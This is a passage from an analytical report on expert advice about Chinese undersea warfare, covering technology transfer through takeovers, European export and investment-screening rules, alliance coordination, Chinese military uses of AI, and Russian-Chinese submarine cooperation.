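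### Which dependencies could be exploited

Schriver also asked Kirchberger whether the West knew enough about China's remaining chokepoints, meaning the supplies that outsiders could cut off, to regulate them. She answered that in some respects "the ship really has sailed". She found it hard to single out one technology because anti-submarine warfare uses so many, and she feared that most of what is commercially available had already reached China.

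She was more hopeful about crewed submarines. They need special materials and a knowledge of quieting that engineers acquire only through experience. For small underwater vehicles, she thought the open questions were whether China could make safe, good lithium-ion batteries and data links fast enough to carry everything the vehicles measure. Her "gut feeling" was that Chinese industry would solve many of these problems.

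Her written testimony is more cautious. When the Commission asked which foreign supplies the United States and its allies could cut off during a conflict, she replied that public sources contain too little about Chinese stockpiles to answer. She mentions one possible weak point, the nickel and cobalt in some lithium-ion batteries, but adds that Chinese engineers recommend lithium iron phosphate batteries to avoid depending on imports. Neither answer gives a government a list of parts to withhold. The Thai sale suggests that such a list would also go out of date quickly, since a dependence that looked serious in April 2023 had a substitute acceptable to the customer by August 2025.

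The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission judged in *Chapter 4 Section 2 Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (November 2023) that tighter American controls would probably not affect future Chinese innovation in missiles and space. It also noted significant progress in Chinese submarine technology and heavy spending on anti-submarine warfare. Kirchberger and others had told the commission much the same about submarines, so the similarity is not evidence that she influenced the chapter.

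### Wolong and ATB Schorch

A foreign buyer can also acquire a technology by purchasing the company that makes it. Kirchberger's German example is ATB Schorch, a medium-sized manufacturer of special electric motors, including motors for submarines. The Wolong Group bought the entire company in 2011. Wolong is a private company and China's largest maker of electric motors. On its website, it also advertises electrical systems for "naval and defense vessels" without specifying which kinds.

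The German side hoped that the new owner would invest in local factories and research. But in a 2019 interview that Kirchberger quotes, Olaf Caplan, the head of the employees' works council at Schorch, said that the purchase was ultimately about transferring know-how to China and moving production there, first of components and eventually of whole products. He also said that the German managers no longer had any say, and that the motors made in China had quality problems that could damage the brand.

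Caplan saw the company from the inside, but he had jobs to defend, and Kirchberger does not give Wolong's side. The case is good evidence that a buyer's promises to invest may not last. It is weak evidence of a military transfer, because the interview concerns the business as a whole and does not show that the know-how behind submarine motors left Germany or reached the Chinese navy.

Kirchberger does not draw a legal conclusion from this story, and her testimony does not propose a specific screening rule. In her SIRIUS article, she calls for an end to transfers that help Chinese undersea warfare. Blocking the sale of a submarine motor maker would be consistent with that, but this is an inference from her general position.

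### The ban on selling MAN's turbines

In a comparable case, the German cabinet blocked the sale of MAN Energy Solutions' gas turbine business on 3 July 2024 on grounds of public security. The company, a Volkswagen subsidiary, had agreed in 2023 to sell the business to a subsidiary of CSSC, the group whose shipyard is building the Thai submarine. MAN supplied its turbines to industrial customers, but gas turbines also power warships, and Kirchberger had described China's dependence on a Ukrainian licence for naval turbines as a weakness similar to that in submarine diesels.

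The MAN sale was easier to judge than the Schorch takeover would have been. The buyer in the MAN sale belonged to a state group that builds warships, so the military connection was clear without a database. Wolong was a private company with a large civilian business, and officials would have had to find out what else it made and which of Schorch's motors went into submarines. The ban on the MAN sale therefore shows that Germany will stop an obvious case, but it is weaker evidence of how Germany would treat the inconspicuous buyers who worry Kirchberger most. Although the ban came fifteen months after her testimony, the timing alone does not show that she influenced it.

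The ban kept the gas turbine technology from a Chinese shipbuilder, but the government did not find another owner for it. After the ban, MAN announced that it would wind down its development of new gas turbines.

### The rules in 2026

German law would treat a sale like Schorch's more strictly today. In 2011 the economics ministry could examine a purchase of 25 percent or more by a buyer from outside Europe, but in most industries the buyer did not have to report it. Now any foreign buyer must report a purchase of at least 10 percent of a company that makes listed military goods. The European military list includes certain electric motors designed for submarines, so the rule would cover a firm like Schorch if its motors met the technical criteria. For buyers from outside Europe, the threshold is 10 percent in critical infrastructure, 20 percent in a group of technologies that includes AI,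 robotics and semiconductors, and 25 percent elsewhere.

Export control is similarly divided. Diesel engines designed for submarines are on the military list, and each EU country decides for itself whether to license such goods. A 2021 EU regulation covers dual-use goods and also allows authorities to require a licence for an unlisted product intended for military use in a country under an arms embargo. In principle, this clause could cover an echosounder below the performance thresholds, but somebody has to suspect the military use first. The 1989 declaration on China is also an uncertain basis for using the clause, because it is a political statement that member states have interpreted differently.

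The EU is also tightening investment screening. Under a 2019 regulation, member states inform one another about foreign takeovers and the Commission may give an opinion, but no country has to screen investments. In December 2025, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed on a replacement that requires every country to screen investments in sensitive fields, including military and dual-use goods. It also covers purchases by foreign investors through EU subsidiaries. The new rules have an eighteen-month transition period, so they cannot apply before mid-2027. The country where a company is located will still decide whether to forbid its sale.

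## Alliance strategy and awareness of Chinese advances, including AI

Governments can coordinate their rules on exports and takeovers only if they roughly agree on the danger. In early 2021, Kirchberger thought that NATO's members did not agree on the danger from China's armed forces. She addressed this problem in *The China Plan*, a report the Atlantic Council published on 22 March 2021. She led the work with Hans Binnendijk, who had held senior posts in the US State Department and on the National Security Council, and they wrote the report with six other people.

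### The China Plan

Kirchberger told the magazine The Diplomat that the plan started from the observation that each ally sees only part of China's behaviour (Kuo, *The China Plan*, 2021). China presents itself to some countries as an investor or indispensable business partner and to others as a bully or a military threat. According to the plan, the allies already shared a view of China's human rights record and its coercive diplomacy. They partly agreed on economic and technological risks, but they mostly lacked a common view of the military threat.

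She traced that last gap to the allies' different positions. The United States protects several states in the western Pacific, which involves it in most of China's territorial disputes. Europeans had concentrated on Russia and largely left military risk out of their dealings with China, although she thought France and Britain had always taken a more global view than Germany.

The plan's main recommendation is closer transatlantic coordination and intelligence sharing, for instance through a permanent Transatlantic Coordinating Council on China, which co-author Franklin Kramer had proposed earlier. The council would identify the priorities all allies share, design a common approach to them and try to narrow the remaining differences. In Kuo's *Transatlantic Cooperation on the China Challenge* (2021), Binnendijk adds that members should regard diplomatic coercion of one as coercion of all,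 but he does not specify what obligations this would create among them.

On security, the paper recommends that Europe depend less on China in infrastructure and defence supply chains, strengthen its own forces in case the United States moves troops to Asia, and help deter Chinese aggression there. Binnendijk told Kuo that NATO had begun to examine Chinese investment and political influence in Europe but had not yet grasped what a war between China and the United States would mean for European security. Kirchberger told Kuo that European governments, the EU and NATO should urgently plan for a military escalation in the western Pacific, both to avoid being caught unprepared and to work together to prevent it. Her recommendations to Congress, by contrast, do not address European institutions directly.

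Kirchberger wanted companies to help governments work out which past dealings with China had gone wrong. Participants from several countries and industries would hold "post-mortems" of the worst technology transfers. The industry workshops she proposed to Congress in 2023 grew out of this transatlantic idea. In 2021 she also said that businesses need clear regulations, reliable intelligence and better guidance, and she repeated the call for clearer guidelines in her written advice to Congress.

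A council of this kind can share intelligence, but its members must also be willing to act on it. Binnendijk conceded that Germany and France seemed reluctant to follow an American lead and that some European governments feared having to choose between Washington and Beijing. In December 2020 the EU had agreed an investment treaty with China without, in his view, adequately consulting the Americans. The European Parliament froze that treaty in May 2021, after China had imposed sanctions on some of its members. In June 2022 NATO stated in its Strategic Concept that China's ambitions challenge the alliance's interests and security. The allies thus moved towards the shared view the report had called for, though China's conduct and Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably contributed more to this shift than the report did.

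The plan also lists fields for cooperation with China, including climate change, global health and nuclear non-proliferation. Binnendijk wants the results closely monitored because China has often promised more than it delivered. The inclusion of climate change matters for German marine science. Kirchberger treats every Chinese oceanographic project as potentially dual-use, but as a lead author of the plan she also endorsed supervised climate cooperation with China.

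### Research money and a legal defence fund

In the two weeks after the plan appeared, Kirchberger published two short proposals of her own in an Atlantic Council series of ideas for President Biden's first hundred days. In both, she asks the administration to act and gives European governments a supporting role.

In *Prioritize Research and Development in Emerging Strategic Technologies* (2021), Kirchberger argues that Western firms compete with Chinese industries that receive huge state subsidies and have profited from years of state-organised technology theft. If China pulls ahead in new technologies, it could set the world's technical standards, weaken Western industry and make it harder for the United States and its allies to keep a military advantage. She recommends that the US administration prioritise research funding for fields such as 5G mobile networks, AI and quantum computing,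 possibly through its planned infrastructure bill, and that European allies make similar investments in their own industries.

Kirchberger does not say how much money AI research should get or which kinds deserve it. Her proposal is also in tension with her account of how technology reaches China. If Chinese partners learn so much from open research, more research will give them more to learn, unless universities also improve their security. But a country that relies only on restrictions will eventually have little left to protect, and China can quickly find substitutes for components it cannot buy, as it did with the Thai submarine engine.

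The second proposal concerns lawsuits. Kirchberger writes that Chinese entities had begun to sue critical scholars for defamation. The scholars had pointed out security risks in 5G networks, uncovered evidence of human rights violations in Xinjiang or spoken out against the intimidation of Taiwan. In her view, most of the suits had little legal merit, but they could last for years, and the defendants had to pay their own lawyers. She feared that other researchers would avoid the same subjects.

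She proposes that Washington and other democracies set up a fund to pay for the scholars' legal defence. The administration would also recommend specialised lawyers, support the scholars in public statements, declare their subjects to be of national security interest and repeatedly raise the matter with Chinese officials. Paying the legal costs would remove the most immediate harm. Declaring a subject a matter of national security is riskier, because Beijing could then more easily dismiss the scholar as a foreign government's agent.

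The EU has since taken a different approach to abusive lawsuits. In cases with a cross-border element, a directive of April 2024 lets courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims against people who speak out on public matters and make the claimant pay the costs. That could help a German sinologist if a Chinese company sued her in Germany, though she would still need money until the court decided. This protection would also matter for Kirchberger's proposed database of organisations that contribute to Chinese undersea warfare. Its publisher would be naming companies as military suppliers and might well be sued for defamation, although Kirchberger does not make this connection.

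### What Europeans know, and the Finnish model

On 17 June 2023, at the Kiel Security Conference, which her institute helped to organise, Kirchberger complained that many Europeans know too little about the measures China uses to gain influence (Kulke, 2023). She said they dismiss "smoking guns" and fail to put clear clues together, so they rarely become more cautious.

The complaint is hard to test because Kulke gives no examples of evidence that Europeans dismissed. But it fits the case of the two German co-authors discussed earlier, whose partners' military ties anyone could have found in a public database.

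As a remedy, Kirchberger recommended to Congress that civilian scientists as well as executives receive training modelled on Finland's national defence courses, with lessons on how their research or products affect national security. The Finnish military has run these courses since 1961, inviting politicians, senior officials, executives, journalists and others in leading positions to study together for several weeks. They learn how the country would keep functioning in a war or another emergency, and they get to know the people they would have to work with.

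Kirchberger reports that the Finnish courses are reputed to raise security awareness throughout society. Finland also has conscription and a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, so it is hard to tell how much of that awareness comes from the courses. A larger problem is that the courses are for people in senior positions, whereas Kirchberger sees the risk in everyday decisions by sales staff and individual researchers. A university president who has attended a course may still not know that a professor of acoustics is writing a paper with colleagues in Wuhan.

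The Federal Academy for Security Policy in Berlin already holds seminars for senior people from government, business and other parts of society, and it could add case studies on technology transfer. Shorter courses at marine research institutes would better reach the people Kirchberger has in mind. Both ideas are inferences from her advice, because her testimony contains no plan for German courses.

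### AI under water

In her testimony, Kirchberger identifies three Chinese developments that involve AI or are likely to. The largest is a network for monitoring parts of the South and East China Seas, especially near the missile submarine base on Hainan. She writes that China wants it to be more ambitious than the seabed microphones the United States used during the Cold War to listen for Soviet submarines between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Chinese network would combine fixed and floating sensors with crewed and uncrewed vessels, and send sound recordings and ocean data to processing centres almost immediately.

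One technique in such a network is multistatic sonar. A ship using ordinary active sonar sends a pulse and listens for the echo itself. In a multistatic system, one device sends the pulse and several receivers listen from different places. A submarine's crew can hear the sender but not the receivers, and a hull that reflects little sound back to the sender may still reflect it towards a receiver elsewhere.

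So many sensors would record far more sound than people could listen to, and software would have to distinguish a distant propeller from fishing boats, whales and rain. Machine learning suits this kind of task, and the Chinese ocean data platform described earlier could help train it. Kirchberger does not explain which parts of the network use AI, referring more generally to "emerging and disruptive technologies". She cites a 2017 Chinese news report that put the network's cost at more than two billion yuan, a modest sum for a system that would make submarines easier to detect in parts of two seas.

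Autonomous underwater vehicles need AI because radio hardly works under water. A vehicle far from its operators has to navigate, avoid obstacles and recognise objects by itself. In April 2018 Harbin Engineering University convened the Qingdao forum on military-civil fusion in the AI industry, where participants discussed intelligent underwater robots and target recognition. Kirchberger also quotes a Chinese securities firm that expected underwater drones, crewed vessels and monitoring systems to form a "new type of underwater network combat system". The firm was writing for investors, so it had a reason to make the market sound promising.

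Since then, China appears to have begun building support ships for very large underwater drones. hartpunkt's *China konstruiert zweites mutmaßliches Mutterschiff für Unterwasserdrohnen* (2026) ("China builds second suspected mothership for underwater drones") describes social media pictures of a second new auxiliary ship, which observers suspect the navy will use to carry and service such drones. If they are right, China expects to use many of them. The pictures cannot show how autonomous the drones are.

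The third development is decision support for submarine commanders. A submerged crew locates other vessels mostly from the direction and character of their sounds. Software could combine these clues with data about the water, estimate the vessels' courses and suggest what to do. Kirchberger's evidence is one line in her table of Chinese organisations, which lists the Institute of Acoustics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as studying such systems. The research has an obvious purpose, because she saw command systems as one of the weaknesses of Chinese submarines, but she does not claim that any Chinese submarine has such a system.

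Kirchberger has given little public advice on AI. She lists it among several fields that deserve research money but does not mention it in any of her five recommendations to Congress. She gave a talk on AI as a weapon at sea, but the announcement, SMM Hamburg's *Dr Sarah Kirchberger on “Weaponization of AI in the Maritime Domain”*, contains only the title and her biography. She has described where the Chinese navy might use AI but has not said which AI research or products Germany should restrict. Her advice on ocean science suggests how she would approach a joint AI project. Software that recognises whale calls uses much the same methods as software that recognises propellers, so a German laboratory would have reason to examine its Chinese partner before sharing recordings and code.

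### Why Russia makes this a European matter

In 2021 Kirchberger told Kuo that closer coordination between China and Russia was forcing Europeans to give up the idea that China's military rise did not concern them. Her most concrete example is the Russian-Chinese symposia on Arctic acoustics, in which Harbin Engineering University takes part. The joint work includes fibre-optic hydrophones. Kirchberger sees the regular meetings as evidence of an established partnership, and she was surprised by Russia's openness in such a sensitive field. Her source is Frank Jüris, who wrote about the symposia in a book she co-edited.

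Better hydrophones in the Arctic could help Russia find NATO submarines near its northern bases, and could help China if it wanted to send missile submarines to the Arctic. Kirchberger notes that Chinese engineers have published on how submarines surface through ice, but that China could not base submarines in the Arctic without Russian permission. Because of China's link with Russia, knowledge shared with a Chinese acoustics institute might reach the Russian navy, which German submarines are most likely to face. This is also an inference, and the symposia alone do not prove that Western knowledge has reached Russia this way.

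Newer evidence on submarines comes from *A Marriage of Convenience* by Maggard (2026), an analyst at the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a research organisation in Washington. Maggard used Russian trade records to trace cooperation between the Russian and Chinese arms industries. Militarnyi's *Russia Transferred Non-Nuclear Submarine Technology to China* (2026) summarises the findings on Rubin, the Russian submarine design bureau. Between August 2015 and April 2023, Rubin made twelve deliveries worth more than 80 million dollars to Chinese naval procurement agencies and the export arm of CSSC, the group building the Thai submarine. The descriptions are vague but probably refer to designs for a non-nuclear submarine.

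Two deliveries from Rubin to the Chinese company, in October 2019 and January 2020, included documents on submarine tests. Some of the tests concerned cavitation, in which bubbles form around a fast-turning propeller and collapse noisily, making the submarine easier to detect. An expert whom Maggard consulted concluded that Rubin had helped the company test its noise-reduction methods. From December 2019 to September 2022, the company also sent Rubin parts for testing a submarine's information and control system. Papers from the last shipment mention a contract for joint design and production.

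In 2023 Kirchberger called a Russian announcement of a jointly designed submarine "cryptic" and thought Russia might become more willing to share its knowledge. These records support her view. Rubin had by then been making deliveries for more than seven years, and at least two of them seem to have concerned quieting. The parts that the Chinese company sent to Rubin suggest that the two also worked together on command systems. Kirchberger considered China weak in both areas. The records do not show whether Russia has handed over its best reactor technology. They also concern conventional submarines, which China is reportedly ceasing to build for its own navy, although some of what its engineers learned about propeller noise would apply to nuclear boats.

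The C4ADS report does not confirm Kirchberger's account of the Arctic work, because none of its case studies deals with polar acoustics. It is also not a wholly independent check, since Maggard thanks Kirchberger, among others, for help with the report. However, the trade records are separate evidence, and stronger evidence than agreement between two analysts who have been in contact.

Maggard also describes limits to the partnership. Beijing seems to hold back when cooperation does not serve its own technological ambitions, and it needs Western markets, capital and technology more than it needs Russia. European governments may therefore have some leverage over China's dealings with Moscow. But this also complicates Kirchberger's wish to end transfers that help Chinese undersea warfare, because China would have more reason to seek Russian help if it had less access to Western technology.

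The war in Ukraine gives most Europeans a more immediate reason to worry about China than Arctic hydrophones do. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China-Russia Fact Sheet* (2026) describes China as the decisive outside supporter of Russia's war, through its oil purchases and supply of dual-use goods. In return, China gets cheap energy, advanced military technology and lessons from the battlefield. The two navies also train together, and recent submarine exercises suggest they could cooperate in a Pacific crisis, as Woody (2026) reports in *How deepening ties between Russian-Chinese submarines could impact the US military*.

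### Is Chinese strength overrated?

Two prominent American analyses in 2026 argued that outsiders overestimate China's armed forces. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who commanded US forces in the Pacific and later served as director of national intelligence, wrote in Foreign Affairs that China cannot conquer Taiwan and is unlikely to be able to do so soon. A Norwegian report on his essay, Teknisk Ukeblad's *Tidligere amerikansk etterretningstopp advarer mot vestlig Kina-hysteri* ("Former American intelligence chief warns against Western hysteria about China"), sets out his reasons. He thinks current trends in military technology favour Taiwan and the United States. In his view, China has spent heavily on aircraft carriers, which impress in peacetime, but an invasion would require forces that can cross the strait quickly, and corruption has wasted part of the money. He adds that American warships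 spent weeks within range of Iranian missiles without being hit, although China and Russia tried to help Iran track them.

In *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, Shugart (2026) disputes part of this. China has modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious vehicles, developed equipment for landing troops without a port and rapidly expanded its missile forces. These preparations weaken Blair's claim that Beijing has neglected the means of invasion, but they do not show that an invasion would succeed. Shugart grants in War on the Rocks that the sceptics' arguments have some validity.

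Blair's essay bears mainly on Kirchberger's call for contingency planning. If Blair is right that China cannot take Taiwan, a deliberate invasion is less likely and Europe has more time to prepare. A war could still begin with a blockade, an accident or a misjudgement in Beijing, and European governments would need a plan for that too. Whether Blair is right hardly affects Kirchberger's case for withholding undersea technology. She wants to preserve an advantage that the United States still has, and Blair's confidence depends on such advantages lasting.

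The second analysis is much closer to Kirchberger's own field. In *Peace Disease*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) call submarine and anti-submarine warfare an "Achilles' heel" of the Chinese navy. They find that the navy has been slow to develop modern aircraft, ships and methods for detecting submarines, although it is working to improve. They looked for weaknesses to balance other studies of the PLA, so the study is not an overall assessment. But they interviewed military personnel from six countries and territories who have dealt directly with Chinese forces, and Kirchberger's open sources mostly lack such evidence.

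Like Kirchberger, Jones and colleagues judge that China is behind. Their assessment does not contradict her view that the gap is closing, but it gives reason to doubt how soon the surveillance network will matter in a war. They expect the PLA to have serious trouble identifying and attacking targets it has not planned for. A submarine that a sensor detects for a few minutes is such a target, so better detection software would be of limited use if no ship or aircraft could attack in time. They also think that pairing a military commander with a political commissar could slow decisions in combat, and a program that advises submarine commanders would not change that arrangement.

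Jones and colleagues want the United States and its allies to exploit this weakness by quickly producing large numbers of cheap underwater drones for tasks ranging from gathering intelligence to laying mines. China could respond by building its own drones with many of the same commercial batteries, sonars and navigation programs. Even a European government that considers the PLA overrated would therefore have a reason to check who is buying these products.
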